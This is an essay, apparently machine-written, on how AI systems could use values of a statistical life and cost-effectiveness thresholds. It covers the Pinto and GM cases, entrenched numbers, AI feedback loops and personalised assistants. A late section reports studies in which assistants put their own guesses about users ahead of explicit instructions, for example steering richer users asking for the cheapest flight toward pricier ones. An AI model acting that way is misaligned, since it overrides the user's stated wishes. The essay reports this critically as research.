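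If an AI defers to an official rate, pressure on the body that sets the rate can also change the AI's tradeoffs. British ministers raised NICE's threshold as part of a trade deal, and the EPA stopped valuing the health gains from cleaner air. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo notes that the ruling makes it clearer who is responsible for what agencies do. The ruling also makes it easier for a president to change an agency's numbers.

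### When car makers put a price on death

In 1972 a car rear-ended a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway. The fire killed the driver and seriously injured the passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to $3.5 million. The case became famous for a Ford document comparing the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the lives they would save. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) charged that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because its cost-benefit analysis showed they weren't profitable.

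Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that Ford's document concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford wrote it in anticipation of a federal safety rule. According to WardsAuto, which draws on research by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, the document covered American vehicles in general, was meant for regulators, and didn't compare the cost of a redesign with the cost of lawsuits. Ford's figures support the point that it covered more than the Pinto. Ford put the cost at $11 per vehicle and $137.5 million in total, which implies 12.5 million vehicles, while Mother Jones counted a little over two million Pintos on the road.

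The Pinto's safety record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. But the Pinto's rate of fatal fires after rear-end collisions was about a fifth higher than that of other small cars.

Ford estimated the benefits of the change at $49.6 million, using $200,000 for each death. Viscusi traces that figure to what courts awarded bereaved families, which was mostly lost income. Schwartz found that Ford put a value on life because federal regulators did. Both accounts could be true, because regulators often used lost earnings too, and the US workplace safety agency still did in the early 1980s. If Ford was following official practice, it was doing roughly what deference would require, and the practice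 was badly wrong. Values 2.8 times as high, or about $554,000 per death, would have made the benefits equal the costs.

General Motors made a similar calculation in 1973. Its engineer Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, later reduced to around $1 billion, to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59 per car.

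Viscusi calculates that, at a VSL of $7 million, moving the tank would have been worth $77 per car. That VSL is in 2000 dollars, and prices had nearly quadrupled since 1973, so the benefit in 1973 dollars is about $20, still more than twice the cost. Any value above about $780,000 per death would have justified the safer design, so a proper VSL would have protected GM's customers better than court awards did.

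Deferring to official rates might not have helped GM in court. Viscusi gave nearly 700 people eligible for jury service written accounts of a car company that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per death. Different groups read different versions of what the company had done before deciding.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
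|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each death at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each death at $3 million, the regulator's VSL at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Did an analysis but ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Did an analysis and explained how such studies had improved its cars | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the regulator's VSL was right to reject the safety change by the regulator's own test, since the change cost more than $3 million per death prevented, but it still faced the largest awards. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor, a figure people felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. Real juries hear days of evidence and deliberate, so their awards might differ, but the results fit what happened to the car makers. After a crash, jurors compare an $11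 part with a person who burned to death, and they don't see the thousands of drivers who would have paid $11 for a part they never needed.

Viscusi suspects that fear of such verdicts helped turn GM against open discussion of safety, though he accepts that nobody has shown this. GM told its staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in reports. It took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths. At the transport department's VSL at the time, $9.1 million, preventing those deaths was worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of the recall. The largest fine regulators could impose was $35 million.

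To encourage companies to do these calculations, Viscusi proposes a "safe harbour". If a company followed federal methods and used the transport department's VSL, injured people's lawyers could not introduce the analysis as evidence against it. The company could use the analysis in its defence if the safety measure had failed the test, but would get no protection if it had left out a measure that passed. Viscusi also suggests that companies could file their analyses with the department for approval. That would answer the worry that the basic proposal hides from the public the calculation that a published VSL is supposed to make visible.

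The proposal extends to automated vehicles, whose designers make such tradeoffs in software. Suppose a driving system could pass parked cars more slowly, adding three seconds to each of 100 million trips a year. Passengers would lose about 83,000 hours a year, worth $1.7 million at the health department's rate for unpaid time. The transport department currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so by these rates the change is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death every eight years. If the designers rejected the change and a child then died, a lawyer could tell the jury that the company had valued three seconds of passengers' time above the child's life.

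A designer who expects this has a reason to let the system learn its driving style without stating a rate. A safe harbour would reduce that incentive. But Viscusi argues for the VSL on the grounds that companies should provide the safety their customers would choose if they understood the risks. That argument does not cover the child on the pavement, who is not a customer.

### Borrowed authority

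When the routing system rejects a shortcut because it values the risk at $14,100, the result depends on moral choices, such as counting everyone's life equally and letting a large enough saving justify a danger to a child. Critics see this as a kind of values laundering, because the calculation makes a political choice look technical. The LPE Project's *Let's Politicize Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes the methods behind the VSL as arbitrary and argues that they put a "patina of rationality" on a moral choice.

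Banzhaf gives an older example from 1948, when the US National Park Service asked ten experts how to value outdoor recreation and nine replied that nobody could. The service decided to count what visitors spent on their trips, because it could measure spending objectively. A family that camped for free therefore added almost nothing to a park's measured value, however much they loved it. The service's choice of measure was also a judgement about what parks are for.

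Calling the VSL "arbitrary" goes too far, because evidence constrains it, and leaving the rate unstated would hide the moral choices even more. Still, the objection is a good reason for an AI to state the assumptions behind its number. Banzhaf recommends that analysts show who gains and who loses, give results under several sets of weights, and leave the decision to elected authorities. An AI could do this for a public official who has time to read the results, but not when it must decide at once whether a van turns left or right.

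Deferring to official rates is also harder to justify when the AI works for a private company. A public body's authority over a number comes from the job the law gives it. The transport department adopted its VSL for its own analyses, and NICE's threshold applies to its own appraisals. A system that drafts a rule for the department should use the department's VSL for the same reason a civil servant should. But nobody has given the department the job of deciding how a delivery company's software treats pedestrians in every situation the law leaves open. A company that adopts the figure does so on its own authority and can't tell parents that the government approved the risk, though it can say that it didn't invent a number to suit itself.

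The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec don't fill this gap, because neither sets a VSL or tells models to adopt a public body's. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm would be, and whether the people at risk have consented. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour the user's autonomy. Claude should also avoid damaging the institutions that support good government and collective decisions. That gives it a reason to take an official rate seriously, but someone still has to decide when the rate applies. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, and tells models not to pursue the good of humanity directly unless someone asks them to.

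### Where the number stops working

A VSL describes small changes in risk, spread over many people, in one country and period. The earlier square-root model shows what happens beyond small changes. To remove a risk *p*, its person with $2 million of lifetime wealth and a VSL of $4 million would pay up to

$2 million × [1 − (1 − p)²],

and to accept it they would want at least

$2 million × [1 ÷ (1 − p)² − 1].

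| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 1 in 100 | $40,000 | $39,800 | $40,600 |
| 1 in 2 | $2 million | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| 9 in 10 | $3.6 million | $1.98 million | $198 million |

Multiplying a risk of death by the value of a statistical life (VSL) works well for risks up to about 1 in 100. At 9 in 10, the result is more than the person owns but a tiny fraction of what they would demand to accept the risk.

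People's choices can differ from the VSL even at small risks when someone makes them less safe than before. In a study that Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 for an insecticide that lowered their risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the new version instead raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy it at any discount. The rest wanted $2.86 off, about 14 times as much per unit of risk. Viscusi thinks the VSL is still the right measure unless this gap is rational, because people may be overreacting to bad news. But for an AI that adds a new danger to a street, it is safer to treat the VSL as the minimum value of the harm than as the full value.

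The figure also goes out of date and doesn't apply well in other countries. The regulator's VSL in Viscusi's jury experiment was $3 million, and the transport department now uses $14.2 million. A model that learned an American value from old documents, or applied it in Ethiopia, would be relying on a rate that the regulator never set for that time or place.

Official rates also don't apply to rescues or to choices between named people, according to the official guidance. If two injured drivers need the only rescue helicopter, the VSL is the same for both, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

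Catastrophes are the hardest case because the arithmetic still produces an answer. Suppose each of 340 million Americans faces an extra one-in-a-million risk of death. That is 340 expected deaths, and removing the risk is worth about $4.8 billion at the health department's VSL. The value is the same whether the risks are independent, so that roughly 340 people die, or there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together. But the wage studies behind the VSL measured the extra pay workers wanted for risks to their own lives, when their families and country would survive. They contain no information about what people would give up to prevent a catastrophe that killed them, their families and everyone else in the country.

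## How a shared number becomes entrenched

A number is entrenched when it stays in use because many decisions depend on it, whether or not the evidence still supports it. EPA's value of a statistical life, still based on studies from 1974 to 1991, is an example. A number may become entrenched because it is convenient, because changing it could unsettle earlier decisions, because some groups profit from it, or because the independent evidence that could correct it has disappeared. AI systems could make that loss of evidence much more common.

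### The $50,000 QALY

In the 1990s, American researchers often judged whether a treatment was good value by comparing its cost per QALY with $50,000. No public body had set that figure. Scott Grosse traced its history and found that it first appeared as a benchmark in 1992 and became popular after 1996. According to passages quoted in afrakt's *History of the $50k QALY threshold*, many researchers who used it cited no source, and others cited sources that didn't support it. The economists Garber and Phelps called it arbitrary and attributed it more to the appeal of a round number than to any argument for that amount. Neumann and Kim (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds used by study authors, 1990-2021*, agree that it had "little theoretical or empirical justification".

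The $50,000-per-QALY threshold is usually traced to kidney dialysis, which Medicare has paid for since the 1970s, on the reasoning that Americans must value a QALY at what dialysis costs. But paying for a treatment shows only that the payer values a QALY at that price or more, so dialysis would set a minimum for the threshold, while researchers were using $50,000 as a maximum. The cost has also changed. *Cost-effectiveness of precision medicine*, a 2019 review, puts dialysis at $130,000 per QALY but still describes $50,000 as the most common American threshold. Grosse concluded that the appeal of a round number mattered more than the value of dialysis. Even so, in 2020 *Daily almond consumption in cardiovascular disease prevention via LDL-C change* stated that the US government had established the ratio in the 1970s.

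Use of the $50,000 threshold eventually declined. Healthcare Economist's *How have US cost-effectiveness thresholds changed over time?* (2023) summarises Neumann and Kim's data. Among studies that stated a threshold, the share using $50,000 fell from 43.6 percent in the 1990s to 13.8 percent in the most recent period, ending in 2021, while the share using $150,000 rose from zero to 25.9 percent.

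American consumer prices nearly doubled between 1992 and 2021, so an analyst who still used $50,000 in 2021 was using a threshold worth about half the original, although nobody had decided to halve it. The newer thresholds are round numbers too, and they don't reflect an international consensus. *Cost-effectiveness thresholds used in the United States vs most favored nations* (Yu, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,876 studies from the United States and eight other rich countries. After adjusting for the type of treatment and disease, it estimates that since 2020 about 87 percent of American studies that state a threshold have used one above national income per person, compared with 52 percent in the other countries. Tighter health budgets in those countries may explain some of the gap.

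### What keeps a number in use

Researchers who used the $50,000 figure could compare their results with earlier studies and didn't have to defend the choice. Someone who proposed $73,000 would have had to explain why. Each researcher's decision was sensible, but repeated use made the figure look better established than it was.

Revising a threshold can also unsettle other parts of the analysis. Pandya, Paulden and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in author-reported cost-effectiveness thresholds in the United States*, point out that analysts usually discount future costs and future health at the same rate, often 3 percent. That is consistent only if the threshold stays constant after inflation. If a QALY will be worth more money in ten years than it is today, analysts should discount health more slowly than costs. In American studies from 1995 to 2018, average thresholds rose enough to imply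 a rate of about 2.45 percent for health. This corresponds to real growth in the threshold of

1.03 ÷ 1.0245 − 1 ≈ 0.5 percent a year.

Most of the rise came after 2014, and the earlier data are consistent with equal rates. But anyone who accepts the rise has a reason to recalculate old results for treatments whose benefits arrive late, such as vaccines.

Drug companies benefit from a higher threshold, and insurers from a lower one. If a drug adds half a QALY and has no other effect on costs, its maker can charge up to $25,000 at a threshold of $50,000 per QALY and up to $75,000 at $150,000. Companies plan research around the higher price and would lose money if the threshold fell. Healthcare Economist reports that industry-funded studies tend to cite higher thresholds. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 analyses, about 30 percent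 of them sponsored by companies. The sponsored analyses had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per QALY, and more than three times the odds of reporting one below $150,000. This doesn't prove that companies distort the results, because they may sponsor studies of products they expect to do well.

An accepted number can also influence the studies meant to test it. American wage studies were the first to estimate the VSL from behaviour. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Anchoring biases in international estimates of the value of a statistical life* (2017), suggest that researchers and journals in other countries may use the American figures to judge which estimates are believable. In later work on surveys, Masterman and Viscusi attribute about 90 percent of the average published value to selective publication, possibly because American estimates serve as an anchor. If they are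 right, estimates should bunch more closely around the usual range as studies accumulate. Champonnois, in *Anchoring effect of VSL estimates on previous studies*, tested this on OECD survey data and found a pattern consistent with it. Better methods could also bring estimates closer together, but an agency shouldn't assume that agreement between studies independently confirms its VSL.

### When many systems share an error

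Suppose the true VSL is $10 million and a thousand AI systems all use $14 million. All of them will recommend some safety measures that cost more than they are worth. If each system instead made its own estimate, with independent errors of typically $4 million, some would recommend too much safety and others too little. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the expected total loss would be the same in both cases.

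The difference is that independent errors are easier to find. Anyone who compared the thousand estimates would see that they disagreed, and averaging them would reduce the typical error to

$4 million ÷ √1,000 ≈ $126,000.

If every system has copied the same number, comparing them reveals nothing.

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each user's own. Suppose two employers hire in turn. If both use the same ranking, the second hires the next candidate on a list that contains the same mistakes. If the second uses a separate ranking, that ranking adds new information about the candidates, which can outweigh its lower accuracy.

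*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss from monoculture in one model of hiring and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates. Employers did worst when they all used one ordinary estimate, better when they used separate estimates, and best when they all used the average of the separate estimates. An official VSL resembles that average because it combines many studies, so sharing it can be better than having each AI form its own. The advantage lasts only as long as the studies contain independent information.

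Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a monoculture is that people in it may stop exploring. In another simulation, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options with unknown success rates, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone saw the same record, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option, and nobody would then collect the evidence that could show it was better. Several groups with separate records identified the better option more often. Similarly, if every employer uses one VSL to decide between safer machines and higher pay, nobody learns whether workers would have preferred a different balance. But a few people who ignore the common advice can be enough to prevent this.

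Asking several AI models for a second opinion may not expose a bad number. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share mistakes. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared by models from different companies. These tests had answer keys, but there is no answer key for the value of a statistical life.

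### When AI-set wages become the evidence

Suppose employers let AI systems set the extra pay for dangerous jobs, and the systems use the official VSL. Economists later study those wages to estimate the VSL. Let V be the true VSL, O the official one, and s the share of jobs whose danger pay copies the official value. If the other jobs reflect the true value, an agency that averages across all of them gets

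next official value = s × O + (1 − s) × V.

Subtracting V from both sides gives

next error = s × old error.

Suppose the true value is $10 million and the official value is $14 million. The next estimate will be $12 million if half of the jobs copy the official value, and $13.6 million if 90 percent do. Getting within $1 million of the true value would take two re-estimates in the first case and 14 in the second, or 140 years for an agency that re-estimates once a decade.

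The calculation assumes that the true value doesn't change, that the systems copy the official value exactly, and that the remaining wages measure V without bias. It also assumes that the agency uses only new data and can't tell copied wages from the rest. If the agency also used old data, the estimate would contain fewer copied wages but would respond more slowly to real changes in what people want.

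Small departures from exact copying can make the result much worse. Suppose the systems add 5 percent to the official value to protect employers against lawsuits. If 90 percent of jobs follow them, the next estimate is about $14.2 million, which is further from the truth than before. Repeated re-estimates approach

(0.1 × $10 million) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 1.05) ≈ $18.2 million.

If only half of the jobs follow the systems, the long-run value is $10.5 million. If more than about 95 percent do, the official value rises without limit with every re-estimate. The copied wages would also make the estimate look more precise than it is, because they would all imply nearly the same VSL.

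Competition might prevent some of this. At $14 million, an employer pays $1,400 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If workers would accept $1,000, the employer will get more applicants than it needs and can cut the premium. A simulated freight market gives some support to this idea. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents choose among 20 carriers each day for a month. On the first day, agents built on OpenAI's models sent as many as 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier. That carrier then ran out of capacity and raised its prices, and some of the demand moved to other carriers.

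Markets put less pressure on a company's safety spending. If an AI approves every guard and alarm that costs less than $14 million per death prevented, the company will not see a queue of applicants showing that workers would rather have had some of the money. A researcher who later inferred the value of a statistical life from the company's spending would mostly recover the official $14 million.

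### Experiments on feedback and belief

There is no direct evidence yet of AI systems distorting the VSL in this way, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a similar loop in beliefs. In the model, a group of people and one AI adviser all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and reports an overall view. The adviser combines these reports and announces the result, which everyone treats as new evidence even though it already contains their own views. They therefore count some of their evidence twice, and the adviser then learns from their inflated confidence.

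Let λ₁ be how much the adviser trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the adviser, where 1 means as much as one's own evidence. If

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂

is less than 1, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is more than 1, the group becomes increasingly confident in a false value. With 100 people, trust levels only slightly above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues caution that trust may fall as groups grow, so a large population won't necessarily cross the line. People can also check facts for themselves.

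The researchers then simulated 100 people and an adviser, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, discussing four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The adviser summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people updated theirs. On all four questions, opinion ended near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser, and real people may not follow an adviser as readily.

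Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They studied about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations involving 167,000 people over a year, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. Among heavy users followed individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the declines, and a narrower range of ideas doesn't mean people hold false beliefs.

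Later research suggests that groups made up only of AI agents may be a poor guide to groups that also include people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups kept a better balance. It also cites preliminary evidence that mixed groups polarise less. None of these studies involved money or risks of death. They show how a feedback loop could lock in a false number, but not how likely that is to happen to an official VSL.

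### Learning from behaviour can entrench errors too

An AI that ignored official values and followed people's choices could lock in whatever had shaped those choices. Suppose an assistant infers a VSL of $3 million from the car buyer's past purchases, but she would act on a value of $10 million if she understood the risks. The assistant makes nine out of ten of her safety purchases using the $3 million figure, then updates its estimate from all ten. Even if she is fully informed when she makes the tenth purchase herself, the new estimate is only

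0.9 × $3 million + 0.1 × $10 million = $3.7 million.

If she is still misinformed, the estimate doesn't move at all.

Poverty can persist in the same way. A city that used residents' observed choices to allocate road-safety money would spend less in poor districts, because people there have less money to spend on safety. More of those residents would then be injured and lose earnings, which would lower their apparent VSL further. An official value based on wages can also reflect poverty and misinformation, but applying one average to everyone at least keeps the poorest districts from getting the lowest value.

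Personalised AI would not remove the problem. Qiu and colleagues argue that it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, a loop between one person and one assistant locks in a false belief only if their two trust levels multiply to more than 1, so at least one must trust the other more than its own evidence. This is demanding, but someone who leaves all her shopping to an assistant might meet the condition. Errors in personal estimates may point in different directions, which limits the harm to society as a whole. But they are also private, and nobody can correct them all at once the way an agency can replace a bad official number.

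### Keeping a number open to correction

An expiry date on a shared value would force someone to review the evidence. The US health department's yearly updates only adjust an older estimate, so the expiry date should apply to the studies behind the estimate as well as to the dollar figure. After the date passes, AI systems could keep using the value but test each decision against a wider range until a new value appears.

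Publishing a range, as the health department does, shows the uncertainty but does little to stop the feedback, because a system that sets wages needs a single number and will probably use the middle of the range.

Deliberately varying danger pay would help more. The Army study could estimate what soldiers would accept, even though the Army set the bonuses, because the bonuses varied and soldiers could leave. Employers could similarly let their systems randomly vary the danger pay offered for comparable jobs, within the published range. Economists would then learn from which offers workers accepted, not from the amounts the systems chose. Workers would need accurate information about the risks, and some would object to being paid less than colleagues for the same danger.

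Keeping AI-set wages out of the data would also reduce the error. In the example where 90 percent of jobs copy the official value, suppose employers label those wages and analysts can remove nine-tenths of them. Out of every 100 jobs, 9 copied and 10 independent ones remain, and the next estimate is

(9 × $14 million + 10 × $10 million) ÷ 19 ≈ $11.9 million,

instead of $13.6 million. But labels can't identify indirect influence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that clean data "cannot restore the independence" of behaviour that AI has already shaped. An employer without AI may match a rival's AI-set wages, and a worker may ask a chatbot how much danger pay to demand. Data from before these systems existed avoid the problem, but become less relevant every year.

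Developers could also train AI systems to recognise when many reports have a single source. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models with this training in a simulation where people repeated an AI's reports without adding evidence. The training reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 91 percent, depending on the model and the measure. The simulated people followed a simple formula, so the benefit in practice is uncertain. But a model with this skill might detect that fifty papers citing $50,000 per QALY offer no independent support for that figure.

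All of these remedies need someone to carry them out, and nobody was responsible for revising the $50,000 threshold. NICE was clearly responsible for its own threshold, which still stayed the same for two decades, so a responsible body also needs a fixed review date, money for new studies, and some protection from the companies and ministers who gain from a particular answer. EPA's rule that its science advisers must approve a new VSL offers such protection, but it has also kept a very old value in place. An agency that had to publish its reasons for keeping a number, as well as for changing one, could not let an old value continue by default.

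## How an AI could act when official rates and observed choices conflict

Suppose the delivery company asks its AI system whether to fit its vans with automatic brakes. The brakes would cost $900 per driver per year and lower each driver's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, so they cost $9 million per expected death prevented. At the central VSL that Kearsley gives for the US health department, $14.1 million, the protection is worth $1,410 a year to each driver, and the company should buy the brakes. At the department's low value of $6.6 million, the protection is worth only $660, and the company shouldn't. The drivers' own choices suggest an even lower VSL of $4 million, because routes with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pay $400 more, which is just enough to fill them.

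The system could simply pick one of these numbers. But what it should do depends on why they differ.

### Why the numbers differ

The $14.1 million and the $4 million may both be estimates of what these drivers would give up for safety, in which case at least one is wrong. The drivers may not know that some routes are more dangerous, or the company may have too few pay records to separate the effect of danger on pay from that of long hours. Better evidence should then bring the two estimates closer. For example, the company could tell drivers the death rates and see whether $400 still attracts enough of them to the routes.

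The numbers may instead describe different people. The official value is a national average, and delivery drivers may be younger, poorer or less worried about crashes than most Americans. Both numbers can then be right, and more data will only make the gap clearer. The system has to identify whom the decision affects. Here that is only the company's drivers, whereas a national rule on vans would cover many kinds of driver.

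People may also disagree about whose values should count, and no wage study can settle that disagreement. A manager might accept that the drivers would rather have the money but still think that an employer should protect every worker equally, or that drivers take the $400 only because they are poor.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, faced a conflict like this in 2019. It had hired the research firm IDinsight to survey people similar to those its charities help. According to IDinsight (2019), people in the pilot valued preventing the death of a child under five at $28,486 and the death of someone older at $18,377. The median values among GiveWell's staff were $14,300 and $29,821, so the two groups disagreed about which death was worse. The pilot was small and unrepresentative. A larger survey could reduce the noise, but GiveWell would still have to decide whether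 to use its staff's values or the recipients'.

### Pooling two estimates of one number

If the company's two numbers are estimates of the same thing, the system can combine them and give more weight to the more reliable one. Errors in VSL estimates tend to be proportional, so averaging the logarithms makes sense.

Suppose the official value has a standard deviation of 0.4 in logs as a guide to these drivers' VSL, which means it is probably within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. This has to cover both errors in the official value and real differences between the drivers and the average American. Suppose the estimate from the drivers' pay has a standard deviation of 0.6, or a factor of about 1.8. Weighting each estimate by 1 ÷ (standard deviation)² gives the official value 69 percent of the weight and the pay estimate 31 percent:

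0.69 × ln(14.1) + 0.31 × ln(4) ≈ 2.26,

which corresponds to a VSL of about $9.6 million. The brakes cost $9 million per death prevented, so they narrowly pass. With equal weights, the pooled value is √(14.1 × 4) ≈ $7.5 million, and they fail.

A small change in the assumed errors can reverse the result. If the standard deviation of the pay estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the pooled value falls to $8.6 million and the answer becomes no. Nobody publishes these standard deviations for a particular company's drivers, so the system would have to estimate them. A manager who wanted to avoid buying the brakes could get a no by telling the system to assume a slightly smaller error in the pay data. The system should therefore report the errors it assumed, and say that even on the original assumptions the chance that the drivers' VSL exceeds $9 million is only about 57 percent.

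The same assumptions also allow a rough check on whether both numbers estimate the same quantity. If they do, a gap as large as that between $4 million and $14.1 million would occur by chance only about 8 percent of the time. That is not rare enough to rule out a single quantity, but it is a reason to look for a real difference between the drivers and other people.

### Following the responsible body or the person at risk

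If the system worked for the health department, it could avoid pooling. It would check that the department's value was current and covered this kind of risk, apply the $14.1 million, and also report the low and high results. Other people could easily check the decision. But this procedure repeats any mistake in the department's value, and a private company couldn't use it, because no public body has set a rate for its fleet.

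When only the drivers are at risk, the company could explain what the brakes do and let each driver choose between the brakes and an extra $900 a year in pay. The company wouldn't need to rely on an average, so cautious and daring drivers could each get what they want. Their choices would also be better evidence than the $400 premium, because the drivers would know what they were choosing. The procedure fails if drivers fear losing shifts for requesting brakes, or if they need cash so badly that they can't turn down $900.

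Asking also becomes impractical when an assistant makes hundreds of small decisions for someone. It then has to infer the person's rate from past choices, written instructions or other information.

### Can an AI read a user's rates?

AI models can predict some kinds of choices well from either a person's earlier choices or their written instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs with money prizes, then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 percent of these when it had seen a person's earlier choices and 71 percent when it had only the written instructions. It predicted as well from two earlier choices, if they were not too easy, as from the instructions.

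But the model was right 65 percent of the time when it had no information about the person, so the earlier choices added only nine percentage points. Lotteries also have stated odds and pay out soon, unlike a decision about brakes. When a person's choices and instructions pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two assistants with the same information about the same user could therefore buy different things.

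Predicting which option someone will pick is also easier than measuring how much they would pay. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between hotel rooms for a user, then calculated the value that each model's choices implied for each feature. When the models had no information about the user, their choices implied that access to the hotel's club was worth HK$849 to HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$437 for hotel guests in an earlier study. After the researchers showed the models three past decisions in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the implied value of club access rose to about ten times its earlier level for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 6.4 times for Llama 3.3 70B.

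For Gemini, that comes to about HK$8,500 a night, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. Three choices between rooms at those prices can't show that anyone would pay so much. A shopping assistant that reasoned the same way could see a user buy three cars with good safety ratings and conclude that she would pay almost anything for safety.

The seller's wording also affected the value Llama assigned to club access, which fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when Reusens and colleagues cut a description of the club's breakfasts and cocktails from the prompt. A car maker might similarly raise an assistant's estimate of what a user would pay for airbags by describing them at greater length.

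In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has a stable estimate of a user's preferences. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If both flights cost the same, the model should also estimate that the second would have to be $100 cheaper for the user to be indifferent between them.

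Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave detectably different results in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, and in 2 to 12.5 percent they favoured opposite options. Even the best-fitting set of values typically missed the models' answers by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. An error of 5 percent wouldn't matter for most decisions about safety, but an error of 40 percent could easily reverse the decision on the brakes. People are also inconsistent, and Ford and colleagues didn't test them, so the study doesn't show that models are worse. Still, the results show that an assistant should ask about a tradeoff in more than one way before it relies on the answer.

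People may also not use exchange rates at all. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite interviews in which many people described using threshold rules to make decisions. A driver might refuse any route above a certain level of danger and ignore differences below that level. An assistant could still calculate a VSL from that driver's choices, but the figure would be wrong for most new decisions.

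### When an assistant ignores what the user asked for

An assistant can also put its own guess about a user ahead of the user's instructions. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users than to poorer users who made the same request. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to richer users cost $198 more on average.

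If the user hasn't mentioned price, it may be reasonable for an AI to recommend more expensive flights to richer people, since they will usually pay more for comfort, as they will for safety. This is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

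Stating a maximum price removed nearly all the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests users should give an assistant a number instead of a vague limit. "Pay up to $9 for each one-in-a-million cut in my risk of death" leaves less room for interpretation than "don't spend too much on safety", though Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test instructions about safety.

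Developers can look for such problems by changing only one statement about the user. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this for medical advice. It adds a patient's remark to a case, for example that quality of life matters more than length of life, and checks whether four models change their recommendations.

### Giving the decision back

An assistant that can't infer a user's rate can calculate the break-even value and let the user decide. It would tell a driver that the brakes cost $900 a year and lower the risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is $9 for each one-in-a-million reduction. It could add that the US health department would pay about $14 for the same reduction and that the driver's choice of route suggests about $4. The driver can decide without accepting either number or having a VSL in mind.

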